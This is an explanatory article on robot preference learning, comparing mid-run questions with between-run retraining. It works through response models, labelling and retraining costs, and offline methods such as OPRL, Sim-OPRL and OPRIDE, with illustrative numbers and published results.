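# Asking people for their preferences during a robot's run or between runs

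## Two times to ask: between runs and during a run

Preference learning is a family of methods that let a robot infer what a person wants from their choices between possible behaviours. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula and when people would struggle to demonstrate the task, as they often do with a many-jointed arm. The robot shows a person two options, the person picks one, and the robot adjusts. A run is one continuous stretch of work, such as a car journey or a single attempt at folding a towel. The robot can ask between runs and retrain before the next one, or it can ask during a run and act on the answer immediately. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) proposes a method for asking during a run.

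### A car behind a slower car

A car on a crowded highway comes up behind a slower one and has no lane to its left. It can move one lane to the right and try to overtake, or slow down and stay in its lane. Some passengers would want to overtake and others would rather wait, and the car has no information about which its current passengers prefer.

The car's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action from what it observes. In the simulator Myers and colleagues used, the car has five actions: shift left, shift right, go faster, go slower, or carry on. A *reward function* is a numerical score of behaviour that represents what the person wants, here a mixture of preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. Different passengers have different reward functions, and a variable hidden from the car, the *task vector* (ω), determines which one applies. The car keeps a *belief*,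 a probability distribution over the possible task vectors, and can refine it with a *preference query*, which asks the person which of two or more behaviours they prefer.

The last term is the *Q-value*, the total future reward the car can expect if it takes an action now and acts well afterwards. The Q-value of moving right therefore includes the reward from whatever comes after the lane change, whether that is open road or another slow lorry.

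As an invented example, suppose there are only two kinds of passenger, hurried and patient, and the car's belief assigns each a probability of 0.5. For the hurried passenger, overtaking has a Q-value of 5 and slowing down has a Q-value of 3. For the patient passenger, the values are 1 and 3. Averaged over the belief, both actions have a Q-value of 3, so the car has no reason to prefer either.

### How the robot reads an answer

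People misjudge, or press the wrong button, so the robot needs a *response model*: an assumed formula for how likely a person is to give each answer, errors included. The one that Myers and colleagues use is

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(Q(a₂) − Q(a₁))))

where a₁ and a₂ are the two actions on offer and the Q-values are those of the person answering. The constant β says how reliably answers follow the Q-values. For the hurried passenger the gap between overtaking and slowing down is 2, so with β = 1 the chance of the answer "overtake" is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With β = 3 it rises to 0.998. With β = 0 it is 0.5 whatever the passenger wants, and the answer carries no information. Since β multiplies a difference in Q-values, it means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards, and a designer who doubles every reward has to halve β to keep the same model.

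Now the passenger answers "overtake". The car multiplies the probability of each task vector by the chance that such a passenger would give this answer (0.88 for the hurried one, 0.12 for the patient one) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The probability that the passenger is hurried rises from 50% to 88%. The average Q-value of overtaking becomes about 4.5, against 3 for slowing down, so the car overtakes. If the passenger had said "slow down", the average for overtaking would have fallen to about 1.5. The answer changes only the weights in the average, not the Q-values for each kind of passenger.

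The formula is much older than robotics. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, and it is closely related to the Elo system, which turns a gap in chess ratings into a probability of winning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to short video clips, comparing the summed reward of two clips, whereas Myers and colleagues compare the Q-values of two actions. Someone comparing clips can see what happened, but a passenger choosing between "move right" and "slow down" has to predict what will follow.

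In the formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap grows, but real people still make some errors when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With this assumption, the 0.88 above becomes 0.84, and no answer can have a probability above 0.95, so a single answer can shift the odds by a factor of 19 at most.

A single β also assumes that the person weighed everything relevant. If a passenger thought only about speed when answering, the answer reveals nothing about following distance, but a model with a single β would infer preferences about both. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature of the behaviour its own β for each question. When a feature's β is zero, the robot interprets the answer as if that feature did not exist. They also have the person told which features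 to attend to, which makes it more plausible that the person considered only those features, though the robot is still assuming so.

### The two sequences

Asking between runs usually belongs to a loop that can be called the *batch cycle*:

1. The robot runs its old policy.
2. People give feedback on that run, or on other recorded or proposed behaviour.
3. The robot pauses.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on the feedback.
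5. They check the new policy.
6. The robot starts a new run.

Myers and colleagues describe the same loop, without the check, as the common way to learn from human feedback, and they think it is "highly impractical" when a robot has to adapt on the spot. The pause is a much bigger problem in some cases than in others. With the car, the passenger's answer doesn't take effect until the next journey.

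Mid-run querying goes through a shorter sequence, and repeats it at every step of the run:

1. The robot takes stock of its situation and its current belief.
2. It considers pairs of actions that it might ask about, and estimates how much better it would expect to do if it heard the answer before acting.
3. If no pair promises enough, it acts on the belief it has. Otherwise it asks about the most promising pair.
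4. The person picks one of the two.
5. The robot updates its belief with the response model.
6. It takes the action with the highest average Q-value, and the run continues.

All of this presupposes Q-values for many kinds of passenger, and training has to supply those before the journey begins.

### When the person is asked, and when the parameters change

A designer chooses when to ask the person and, separately, when to change the robot's *learned parameters*, the numbers that training sets inside its policy or its model of the reward. The two sequences make these look like one choice, but published systems use every combination of early and late asking and learning.

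Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, keep both outside the run. Their method generates ten pairs of trajectories at a time, a person compares them, and the method updates its estimate of the person's reward weights before it generates ten more. The batches exist because computing a good question is slow, and a person would otherwise sit waiting for each one. (What changes here is strictly a belief over reward weights, so "parameters" fits a little loosely.)

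Christiano and colleagues still ask people about finished behaviour, but the agent keeps learning without waiting for any particular answer. Three processes run at the same time: a simulated agent acts and improves its policy against a predicted reward, people compare clips of its past behaviour that last one or two seconds, and the reward predictor updates to fit their choices.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the agent both asks for help and learns from it during the run. At each step, the agent estimates whether a human supervisor would want to step in. When the estimate passes a threshold, it requests help, the person takes control, and the policy trains on the person's actions. Taking over for a time like this is called an *intervention*, and it requires more of the person than choosing between two options.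 The arrangement is *robot-gated* because the agent decides when to request help. In a *human-gated* arrangement, the person watches throughout and decides when to step in.

In the remaining combination, a person is involved during the run, but the parameters don't change until the run ends. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, built a human-gated version for two-armed manipulation. An operator takes over when the robot gets into trouble, and a learner trains in the background on data from both the operator and the robot. The learner publishes a new policy after every five successful episodes, and the robot loads it only when an episode ends, so that each episode uses a single policy. The method of Myers and colleagues also belongs here, since its Q-values keep their trained values throughout the run.

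| | Parameters change between runs | Parameters change while the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Person consulted about recorded or proposed behaviour** | Bıyık and Sadigh: batches of ten comparisons | Christiano and colleagues: clips compared alongside training |
| **Person involved during the run** | Myers and colleagues: preference queries; Gu and colleagues: takeovers | Cai and colleagues: takeovers on request, with training in the loop |

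For the passenger behind the slow car, when the question is asked (the row) matters more than whether training continues (the column). Continuous training doesn't help with this overtaking decision if the questions are about last week's clips. An answer given during the drive can help even if the parameters are frozen, as in the method of Myers and colleagues, where it updates the robot's belief. In the method of Gu and colleagues, the effect is also immediate because the operator controls the robot directly, but the robot's own policy doesn't benefit until a later episode.

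A person can also redirect a robot without being asked. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes the robot, which treats the push as evidence about its objective and replans the rest of the movement in real time. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) describes a robot that receives typed guidance while it works and adds the message to the context it uses to make its next decision. In both cases the person has to notice the problem first, whereas a robot that asks a question has to notice the problem itself.

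### What "online" means, and to whom

Myers and colleagues call their questions "online", a word that has other meanings in neighbouring fields. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and reward, online training means gathering new experience with the current policy and learning from it, while offline training means learning from a fixed dataset. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes this distinction. Neither kind of training requires anyone to answer a question.

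The term "batch" is also ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats batch reinforcement learning as another name for offline reinforcement learning, but the thesis avoids the term because it can also mean repeated rounds that gather new data, as in the batch cycle described above.

Researchers who train language models mostly use "online" to mean that preference labels are collected on the current model's own outputs. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), the learner generates two responses in each round, at least one of them from its current policy, and receives a preference between them. The labeller need not be human. *SAIL* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a second language model picks the better response. Some methods are only partly online. *D2PO* (2024) points out that some training schemes sample new outputs but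 score them with a reward model fitted to old preferences. Active learning, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists separately, is the most similar to a robot asking a question, because the model selects what to ask annotators. But it too is a way of collecting training data.

So a system can be online in either of these senses without asking any questions during a run. "Mid-run" is less ambiguous than "online" for describing a question whose answer can change what the robot does next.

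Learning theory uses "online learning" in another, closer sense: an agent faces a sequence of inputs, and its choices count while it learns, with no separate practice phase. But in the standard version, the agent sees the right action after every step, whether or not it asked, and the usual goal is only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero. An agent can meet that goal and still make any number of serious mistakes, provided they become rare enough.

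### What makes a deployment high-stakes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object to that permissiveness in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. Where such harm is possible, they argue, an agent should maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because successes at other steps cannot make up for one failure. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them.

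In a high-stakes deployment, some harm can't be undone and there is no second attempt. Trial-and-error training usually assumes either that no action has permanent effects or that someone resets the world at the start of each episode, which is possible in a laboratory but not on a motorway. Plaut and colleagues conclude that systems in such deployments should have a designated supervisor whom they can ask. But they also show mathematically that, in general, an agent that does not ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Asking occasionally is safer only under further conditions, chiefly that the supervisor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting without irreversible harm.

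Third, a person is waiting during the run, such as a passenger in the car or someone who needs the object moved now. Pausing to retrain would keep them waiting longer, and so would a slow or needless question. Myers and colleagues' method assumes that answers arrive immediately, which they concede may be difficult in urban driving.

They think interrupting someone is worthwhile in three settings. The first is self-driving, where asking could prevent an accident. The second is high-level task planning, where a robot needs to know which job to do next. The third is manipulation (pushing, grasping, opening doors), where the person may have strong views about exactly how the job should be done. Of the possible mistakes, only an accident clearly can't be undone. A robot that fetches the wrong thing has mostly wasted time, and a cup pushed to the wrong spot can usually be moved back.

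The paper's overtaking example is milder than the accident it mentions, because both options can be safe and the open question is which one the passenger prefers. Its driving study with human participants objectively measured driving by how closely the car kept to each person's preferred speed and lane. The study therefore provides evidence about matching preferences, but it doesn't show whether asking a question while the car is moving fast would prevent a crash.

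## What it costs to stop, retrain and rerun

Answering one question takes a few seconds of the passenger's attention while their car is behind the slow one. Retraining their car takes hours, but every later journey may benefit. Which option takes less time overall depends mostly on how many journeys there will be and whether the passengers want the same thing.

### What the batch cycle uses up

The batch cycle has six costs:

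- robot hours under the old policy, while it produces behaviour for people to judge
- harm during those hours, from lost minutes to broken objects
- the time people spend labelling
- training time
- checks on the changed policy before anyone relies on it
- idle hardware during training and checks

Some of these items overlap. If the robot is idle because training is under way, a designer who adds the full four hours to both idle time and training time counts them twice.

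In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the cycle on physical robots, with three tasks that demand high precision. An operator first recorded 100 demonstrations. In each later round, the robot made 50 attempts alone to test the current policy. It then made 50 more (100 for a cable-routing task) with an operator who took over when it failed. The researchers retrained the policy only between rounds. So on two of the three tasks, half of the robot's attempts in each later round were tests. The failures in those tests also showed the researchers where to collect data next.

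The median demonstration took between 10 and 19 seconds, depending on the task. At that pace, 100 attempts would take between 17 and 31 minutes, not counting the time needed to put the objects back. With the operator's help, the robot completed the task in 98% of supervised attempts, so it was doing useful work while it gathered data. Supervision can prevent most of the harm done while the old policy is still running, but it requires an operator's time.

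The operator's time is also more useful at some starting positions than at others. In one example, the policy succeeded 86% of the time, and a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95% of its failures. If the operator had covered all positions evenly, most supervised attempts would have started from positions the robot could already handle. Ankile and colleagues therefore started some attempts where the robot had just failed and the rest in the least explored positions. This worked better than even coverage for the same number of supervised attempts.

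Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds in 43 of them (86%), its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. Safety checks take more attempts because the failures that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Training time on a real arm can be short. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average of 63.0 minutes over five tasks, down from 80.7 minutes with an earlier method, after 20 demonstrations per task. The arm learns while it works and a person intervenes when needed, so training occupies both of them for that hour. An hour of training on a separate computer takes up none of the person's time, and none of the robot's if it would have been switched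 off anyway.

### How much labelling a robot needs

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The contractors made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The researchers estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in rented computing. The experiments used no physical robots that could stand idle or break.

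Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, but this gave poor results. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the early labels did not cover. A designer who plans a single round of labelling may therefore need several.

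*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels needed. Its agent first explores without human input, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips a person sees are varied enough to be worth comparing. Whenever the reward model changes, the method recalculates the rewards for all of the agent's stored experience so that old data stays usable. Lee and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. None of their experiments with human trainers took more than an hour of the trainer's time. Standard benchmark tasks in simulated walking and running needed between 400 and 1,400 labels, which a program supplied instead of a person.

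The figures from 2025 are in a similar range:

- Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, taught four new skills, one of them again a backflip, with 50 human comparisons each. Their benchmark tasks took from 100 to 4,000 programmed labels.
- *CLARIFY* (2025) reports experiments with 100 human labels per training run, in batches of 20.
- In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, 20 at a time.

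At 3 to 5 seconds each, 400 comparisons take 20 to 33 minutes. That is probably optimistic for a physical robot, because all three sets of experiments took place in simulation. In several of these papers, including *PEBBLE* and *CLARIFY*, the researchers also labelled the comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they were looking for.

Comparing whole attempts at a long task, such as setting a table, takes more viewing time than comparing one-second clips. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, get more information from each viewing by asking annotators which of two complete attempts was better on each of several counts, such as speed, carefulness or quality of placement. The robot learns from these answers and makes new attempts, and then the annotators compare again.

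Labelling effort is better measured in minutes than in number of labels, because some questions take longer to answer than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods this way. Each preference question took longer than the simpler labels, yet after 20 minutes of a person's time the preference methods performed considerably better. Preferences alone had no obvious effect on safety, even after 40 minutes.

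### What asking during the run uses up

Someone has to be available to answer the robot's questions during a run. Answering takes their attention, and the robot may have to wait. If the robot doesn't keep the answers, it will ask the same questions on the next run.

People need time to understand a situation before they can choose between options. Christiano and colleagues found that this took a while even with very short clips, and that for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. Someone who joins remotely has to catch up before choosing, while a passenger who has been watching the road already knows the situation.

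Keeping someone available to answer a robot's questions can cost far more than the time they spend answering. If a company pays someone to stand by for a 30-minute run, it pays for all 30 minutes, even if the questions take less than three. Sharing that person among several robots reduces the cost, and how to share staff this way is also the central staffing question for robotaxis. A passenger who answers the questions doesn't add this cost, because they are in the car anyway.

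The user study by Myers and colleagues shows how much attention a poor rule for asking can waste. Each of 22 people took five simulated drives with each of three methods. The researchers' own method asked 8.24 questions on average and never asked the same one at two consecutive steps. A rival method, which asked whenever the car was uncertain about the value of its best action, averaged 10.33 questions, of which 8.51 were such repeats. (The paper doesn't say whether these averages are per drive or for all five, and the difference matters below.)

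A robot can also repeat its questions across runs. Unless a designer adds a way to store its belief about people's preferences at the end of a run, it starts the next run with the same uncertainty.

### Choosing ten questions at once

Choosing each question also takes computing time. Bıyık and Sadigh wanted to improve on a method that chooses questions one at a time. In that method, the computer searches for the pair of trajectories whose comparison would rule out the most candidate reward functions, whichever way the person answers. After each answer, it updates the candidates and searches again. This took 79 to 189 seconds per question across five simulated tasks.

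In their alternative, batch active learning, the computer draws 500,000 possible pairs of trajectories in advance, and for each batch it keeps the 200 whose answers are hardest to predict. Many of these questions are nearly identical. In the version that worked best, the computer repeatedly finds the two most similar and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. The average time per question falls to between 4 and 6 seconds, so the 150 questions that each volunteer answered about the driving task take about 14 minutes of computing instead of 3.3 hours.

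The disadvantage of fixing questions in advance is that the computer picks the tenth before it has the answer to the first. Suppose a passenger prefers one of eight cruising speeds and always answers correctly. A car that asks one question at a time can start in the middle, discard half of the speeds after each answer, and find the right one in three questions. A car that fixes its questions in advance needs seven, one for each pair of neighbouring speeds, and four of the answers will add no new information. At the computing times for the driving task, preparing the three questions would still take about 240 seconds, compared with about 40 for the seven.

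Bıyık and Sadigh prove a limit on this waste. With batches of ten, their guarantee requires at most ten times as many questions as choosing one at a time, even if nine questions in every batch are useless. In a simple test system, choosing one at a time learned more per question. On two of the other tasks it learned poorly, and they suspect that its search had settled on bad questions. They acknowledge that the timings may favour the batch method, since it drew its candidates beforehand while the one-at-a-time method searched afresh for each question.

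Batching works well for labelling between runs because nobody needs any particular answer immediately. Several people can share the work if the robot doesn't have to learn one person's preferences.

### When retraining pays for itself

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that a robot makes 20 runs under its old policy and loses 3 minutes on each because it doesn't know what people want. Labelling takes 60 minutes, and the pause for training and checks takes 240. The batch cycle costs

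20 × 3 + 60 + 240 = 360 minutes.

The alternative is to ask eight questions per run at 20 seconds each, or about 2.7 minutes per run. The comparison also assumes that the robot forgets the answers after each run, that both approaches lead to equally good behaviour, and that a lost minute counts the same for a person as for a robot. Both approaches then lose the same amount of time at 360 / 2.67 = 135 runs, and beyond that the batch cycle loses less. A household robot that runs once a day reaches that point after four and a half months. A fleet that makes 200 journeys a day passes it on the first day, although the pause loses more time if every vehicle has to stop for it.

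The result is sensitive to details that are easy to overlook:

| Change to the example | Batch cycle, in total | Asking, per run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 min | 2.7 min | 135 runs |
| The pause falls overnight, when the robot is off anyway | 120 min | 2.7 min | 45 runs |
| The robot needs three rounds of retraining, each at full cost | 1,080 min | 2.7 min | 405 runs |
| Eight questions are the total for five runs | 360 min | 0.5 min | 675 runs |
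| One operator stands by for each 30-minute run | 360 min | 32.7 min | 11 runs |
| Ten robots share that operator | 360 min | 5.7 min | 64 runs |

The result depends most on whether staff are on standby. With a dedicated operator, asking loses its advantage after 11 runs. A designer who already has suitable recordings could also skip the 20 runs under the old policy, which would lower the first break-even to about 113.

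One round of retraining may not serve everyone if preferences differ by user. If 50 people each use the robot for 10 runs, asking on all 500 runs takes about 1,330 minutes, whether or not their preferences match. One batch cycle takes 360 minutes and is enough if they all want the same thing, but running a separate cycle for each person takes 18,000 minutes.

How much people differ depends on the task. The ten volunteers in the study by Bıyık and Sadigh had similar driving preferences, except for two who were more tolerant of collisions. When the task was to toss a ball towards one of two baskets, some wanted the green basket and others the red, so a policy trained on the average of their answers could disappoint both groups. Torne and colleagues showed that retraining can also produce a policy with adjustable preferences, so one cycle serves people with different tastes.

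Asking takes much less time if the robot remembers the answers. Eight questions on the first run and none afterwards would take 2.7 minutes in total, and the batch cycle would always take longer. If the robot also asked one question on each later run to check that nothing had changed, the break-even would be about 1,070 runs. But stored answers can go out of date or belong to a different passenger, and a mistaken answer would also carry over to later runs.

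**If one early mistake can do serious damage**, the runs under the old policy may account for most of the batch cycle's total time. Suppose each of those runs has a 1% chance of causing damage that takes 3,000 minutes to repair. Over 20 runs, this adds an expected 600 minutes to the batch cycle, bringing it to 960. If asking prevents the damage entirely, the break-even point rises from 135 runs to 360.

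But asking may not prevent all of the damage. If it prevents only half, the remaining risk adds an expected 15 minutes to every run. Retraining the policy so that it no longer makes the mistake would then save time overall after about 54 runs. So a failure that takes up a lot of time is a reason to ask only if the answers prevent it. Otherwise it is a reason to retrain sooner.

Irreparable harm of the kind Plaut and colleagues describe can't sensibly be converted into minutes, so the designer has to avoid all unsupervised runs under the old policy, for instance by collecting comparisons in simulation or by keeping an operator ready to take over. The retrained policy needs the same caution, because if it still had a 1% chance of making the mistake on each run, it would have about a 60% chance of completing a 50-run check without making it.

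## Learning preferences from recorded runs

Existing recordings can replace new runs under the old policy. A driving fleet, for instance, may have thousands of hours of data in which cars overtake, hang back and change lanes. Replaying two clips and asking a passenger which they prefer requires no new physical run, so it puts nobody at further risk. The strongest case for asking beforehand is that nobody has to ride with a half-trained policy, though the finished policy still needs checking before anyone relies on it.

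### From recordings to a policy

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call their version of this OPRL, for offline preference-based reward learning. It has six steps:

1. The computer cuts the recordings into short segments and pairs them at random. The recordings don't have to show good behaviour, or even the task that the person has in mind.
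2. A person compares a few pairs, and the computer trains several reward models on the answers. Each is a neural network that scores every moment of behaviour.
3. The computer searches the pool for the pair whose comparison promises the most information.
4. The person answers, the reward models train on the enlarged set of answers, and the search starts again.
5. When the questions run out, the computer scores every moment in the recordings with the learned reward.
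6. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings.

The reward models form an *ensemble* of seven networks that start from different random numbers. Their predictions tend to agree where people's answers determine the reward and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. Shin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian approximation that needs less computation, in which a single network makes 30 predictions with random parts of it switched off each time.

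They compared two ways of picking a pair. *Disagreement* counts votes. If a fraction p of the networks predict that the person will prefer the first segment, the pair scores p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 for a four-to-three split and zero if all seven agree. *Information gain* also takes account of how confident each network is:

information gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

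where each prediction is a probability that the person prefers the first segment, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches one bit at 50%. Suppose half of the networks predict 51% and the other half 49%. Disagreement is then at its maximum of 0.25, although every network is close to undecided, while the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits. If the predictions are 95% and 5%, disagreement is still 0.25 but the information gain is 0.71 bits. In spite of this weakness, disagreement within the ensemble gave the best policy on three of the five main test tasks.

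### Tests that a trivial reward can pass

The last step of OPRL can succeed for reasons unrelated to the person's answers. Shin and colleagues mostly used an algorithm that imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to an action if it led to more reward than usual from that situation. If every reward is zero, every action gets the same weight and the algorithm copies the recordings, which is enough when they come from an expert.

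To find out how often this happens, Shin and colleagues took 17 standard tasks and replaced the true rewards with zeros, or with the average reward at every moment. By their measure, performance fell by 20% or more on only five tasks. On one hopping task with expert recordings, the policy scored 617 with the constant reward and 572 with the true one. A high score on such a task is therefore not evidence that the robot learned anything from the questions.

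Which tasks are suitable also depends on the learning algorithm. On one simulated running task, the constant reward lowered the score only from 4,138 to 3,935 with the imitation-based algorithm, but from 5,603 to 1,145 with another common algorithm. Anyone evaluating a preference method therefore has to repeat the check with their own algorithm and data.

### What a few answers can teach

On the tasks that passed the check, a score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and zero means it did no better than random actions. A program answered the questions without errors. In a small maze, ten questions chosen by disagreement gave a score of 93.5, against 78.2 for ten random questions. In a larger maze, 15 questions gave 86.4 when chosen by disagreement and 71.6 when chosen at random. The running robot needed 200 questions, 50 at the start and then 15 rounds of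 ten, and scored 113.7 with questions chosen by disagreement, against 96.1 with random ones.

Shin and colleagues write that choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but in their results for merging traffic, random questions scored higher (110.1 versus 89.0). Each score is an average of only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

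A policy learned from recordings can produce behaviour that none of them contain. The recordings showed a simulated ball moving between random points in an open maze, and no segment included a full lap. One of the researchers compared segments, preferring those that went counter-clockwise, and the resulting policy circled the maze indefinitely. A policy chooses an action at each position, so it can combine useful parts of different recordings. In a different maze, the ball learned from the answers to 25 questions to take a longer route around an area that the person wanted it to avoid.

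Six volunteers also taught the system, and all succeeded in teaching the orbit. On a second task, reaching a goal in a maze, policies trained on their answers scored 117 on average when questions were chosen by disagreement and 120 when they were chosen at random, compared with 135 for the true reward. The ensemble took too long to retrain while a volunteer waited, so each volunteer had answered 100 random questions in advance, and the computer could only choose 15 from those. This is probably why choosing questions by disagreement brought no benefit here. Shin and colleagues think that choosing well matters more when the pool is larger.

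### Asking about imagined runs

A computer can also generate new behaviour to ask about. It needs a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the robot's action. It can apply the model repeatedly to simulate a whole run, then show that run to a person without moving the robot.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, drew their questions from the runs that a planner simulates anyway while searching for a good action. In a simple maze, their robot reached a success rate of 100% after 30 real training runs and 60 answers from a program. Lee and colleagues' method, *PEBBLE*, needed 200 training runs with the same number of answers. But learning the dynamics model first took 1,000 exploratory runs, compared with 150 for *PEBBLE*, so the totals for a single user were 1,030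 and 350 runs. Since the physics of the maze is the same for everyone, several users can share one dynamics model. If they can also share *PEBBLE*'s exploratory runs, both methods need 1,150 runs in total for five users, and the dynamics model saves runs when there are more than five.

Learning the dynamics can also reduce the number of answers needed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model on features first learned by predicting what follows an action. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method needed 50 answers to reach the performance that earlier methods reached with 500.

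The method of Liu and colleagues still has to act in the real environment while it learns. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement with Sim-OPRL, which learns its dynamics model from existing recordings alone. Sim-OPRL keeps an ensemble of reward models and trains the best policy for each. It then simulates runs of these policies and asks for a preference between the two runs where the answer is hardest to predict. Its questions therefore cover only policies that could still turn out to be the best, whereas OPRL may ask about any uncertain segment, including bad behaviour that no sensible policy would repeat.

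Imagined runs are only useful where the dynamics model is accurate. Sim-OPRL therefore trains several dynamics models and penalises behaviour on which they disagree. The final policy maximises

predicted reward − λ_R × (disagreement about the reward) − λ_T × (disagreement about the dynamics)

where the designer sets λ_R and λ_T according to how cautious the policy should be. Researchers call this *pessimism*, because it treats doubtful behaviour as worse than its predicted reward.

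Pace and colleagues counted the answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the simulated running robot, Sim-OPRL needed 50 and OPRL 71. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 and OPRL 642. A third method, which could try out new behaviour in the sepsis simulation, needed 75. Asking the extra 150 questions is reasonable when the alternative is experimenting on real patients, but it may not be for a robot that can practise safely.

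### Asking about what matters for the best policy

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, went back to asking about recorded segments but changed how the computer chooses them. Suppose two actions end the task immediately, each with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. Two other actions earn exactly zero but lead to a much better situation. A method that asks about the most uncertain rewards will ask about the first two actions, even though a good policy would take neither.

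OPRIDE looks instead at *values*, the total future reward expected from a situation. It trains two value functions, V₁ and V₂, from two reward models, and asks about the segments A and B with the largest

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

If V₁ gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 6, the result is 7, and the person's answer should help show which function is closer to the truth. If V₂ were simply 2 lower than V₁ for both segments, the result would be zero, which is appropriate because both functions would predict the same preference.

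The other change deals with *over-optimisation*. A policy that maximises a learned reward favours whatever the reward model overrates, and a model trained on few answers makes many errors of this kind. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks for one simulated walking robot. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, so very good and very bad moments received similar rewards. Policies based on the learned rewards did substantially worse than policies based on the true ones.

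OPRIDE counters this by changing the *discount factor*, the number by which an algorithm multiplies future reward at each step. It lowers the factor from the usual 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of recorded moments where the value estimates vary most. A future reward keeps about 90% of its weight over ten steps at 0.99, but only about 3% over ten steps at 0.7, so the policy relies less on distant rewards that may not exist.

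A program answered ten questions on each of ten simulated manipulation tasks. OPRIDE's scores average 67.3 (the paper gives 65.3), compared with 30.4 for OPRL and 57.0 for the best of the other methods. Most of the gain over OPRL seems to come from the choice of questions. On a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scored 79.0, but 9.7 when it kept the lower discount factor and instead chose questions by disagreement about rewards. Training the reward models and the policy took about an hour on one graphics card. Fifteen people also compared clips from five Atari games, each making 50 comparisons per game, and OPRIDE did best on all five.

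Yang, Hu and colleagues also repeated the test with trivial rewards. On a sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and a reward of zero scored 29.0, so the answers clearly helped. On a pushing task, the two scores were nearly the same, at 59.1 and 57.5. OPRL scored 10.6 on the pushing task, so using ten badly chosen answers can give a lower score than using none.

### Behaviour that the recordings lack

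All of these methods depend on *coverage*, the extent to which the recordings include the situations and actions that a good policy would need. One measure of coverage is the ratio of the time the best policy would spend on something to the time the recordings spend on it, each as a share of the total. If the best policy would spend 10% of its time overtaking and the recordings spend 0.1% of theirs, the ratio for overtaking is 100. Yang, Hu and colleagues prove a limit on the error when people answer questions about recordings, and one part of that limit grows with the square root of the largest such ratio. That part shrinks with more recordings but not with more answers. Offsetting a ratio of 100 would take roughly 100 times as many recordings, and if no car in the recordings ever overtakes, the guarantee places no limit on the error.

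Learned models and pessimism may reduce this problem. A dynamics model can combine pieces of different recordings into runs that never took place, and pessimism keeps the policy away from the parts that the model cannot predict. Pace and colleagues found support for both. The guarantee for their method, Sim-OPRL, no longer depends on whether the segments that people compare include good behaviour, and performance fell in a small test problem when they removed the penalty for uncertain dynamics.

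Their guarantee still depends on coverage in the dynamics model. Suppose a designer will accept a policy that falls short of the best one by at most ε, and errors in the dynamics model account for ε_T of that shortfall. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε = 20, a dynamics model that accounts for 15 points requires nine times as many answers as one that accounts for 5. If it accounts for all 20, no number of answers is guaranteed to be enough.

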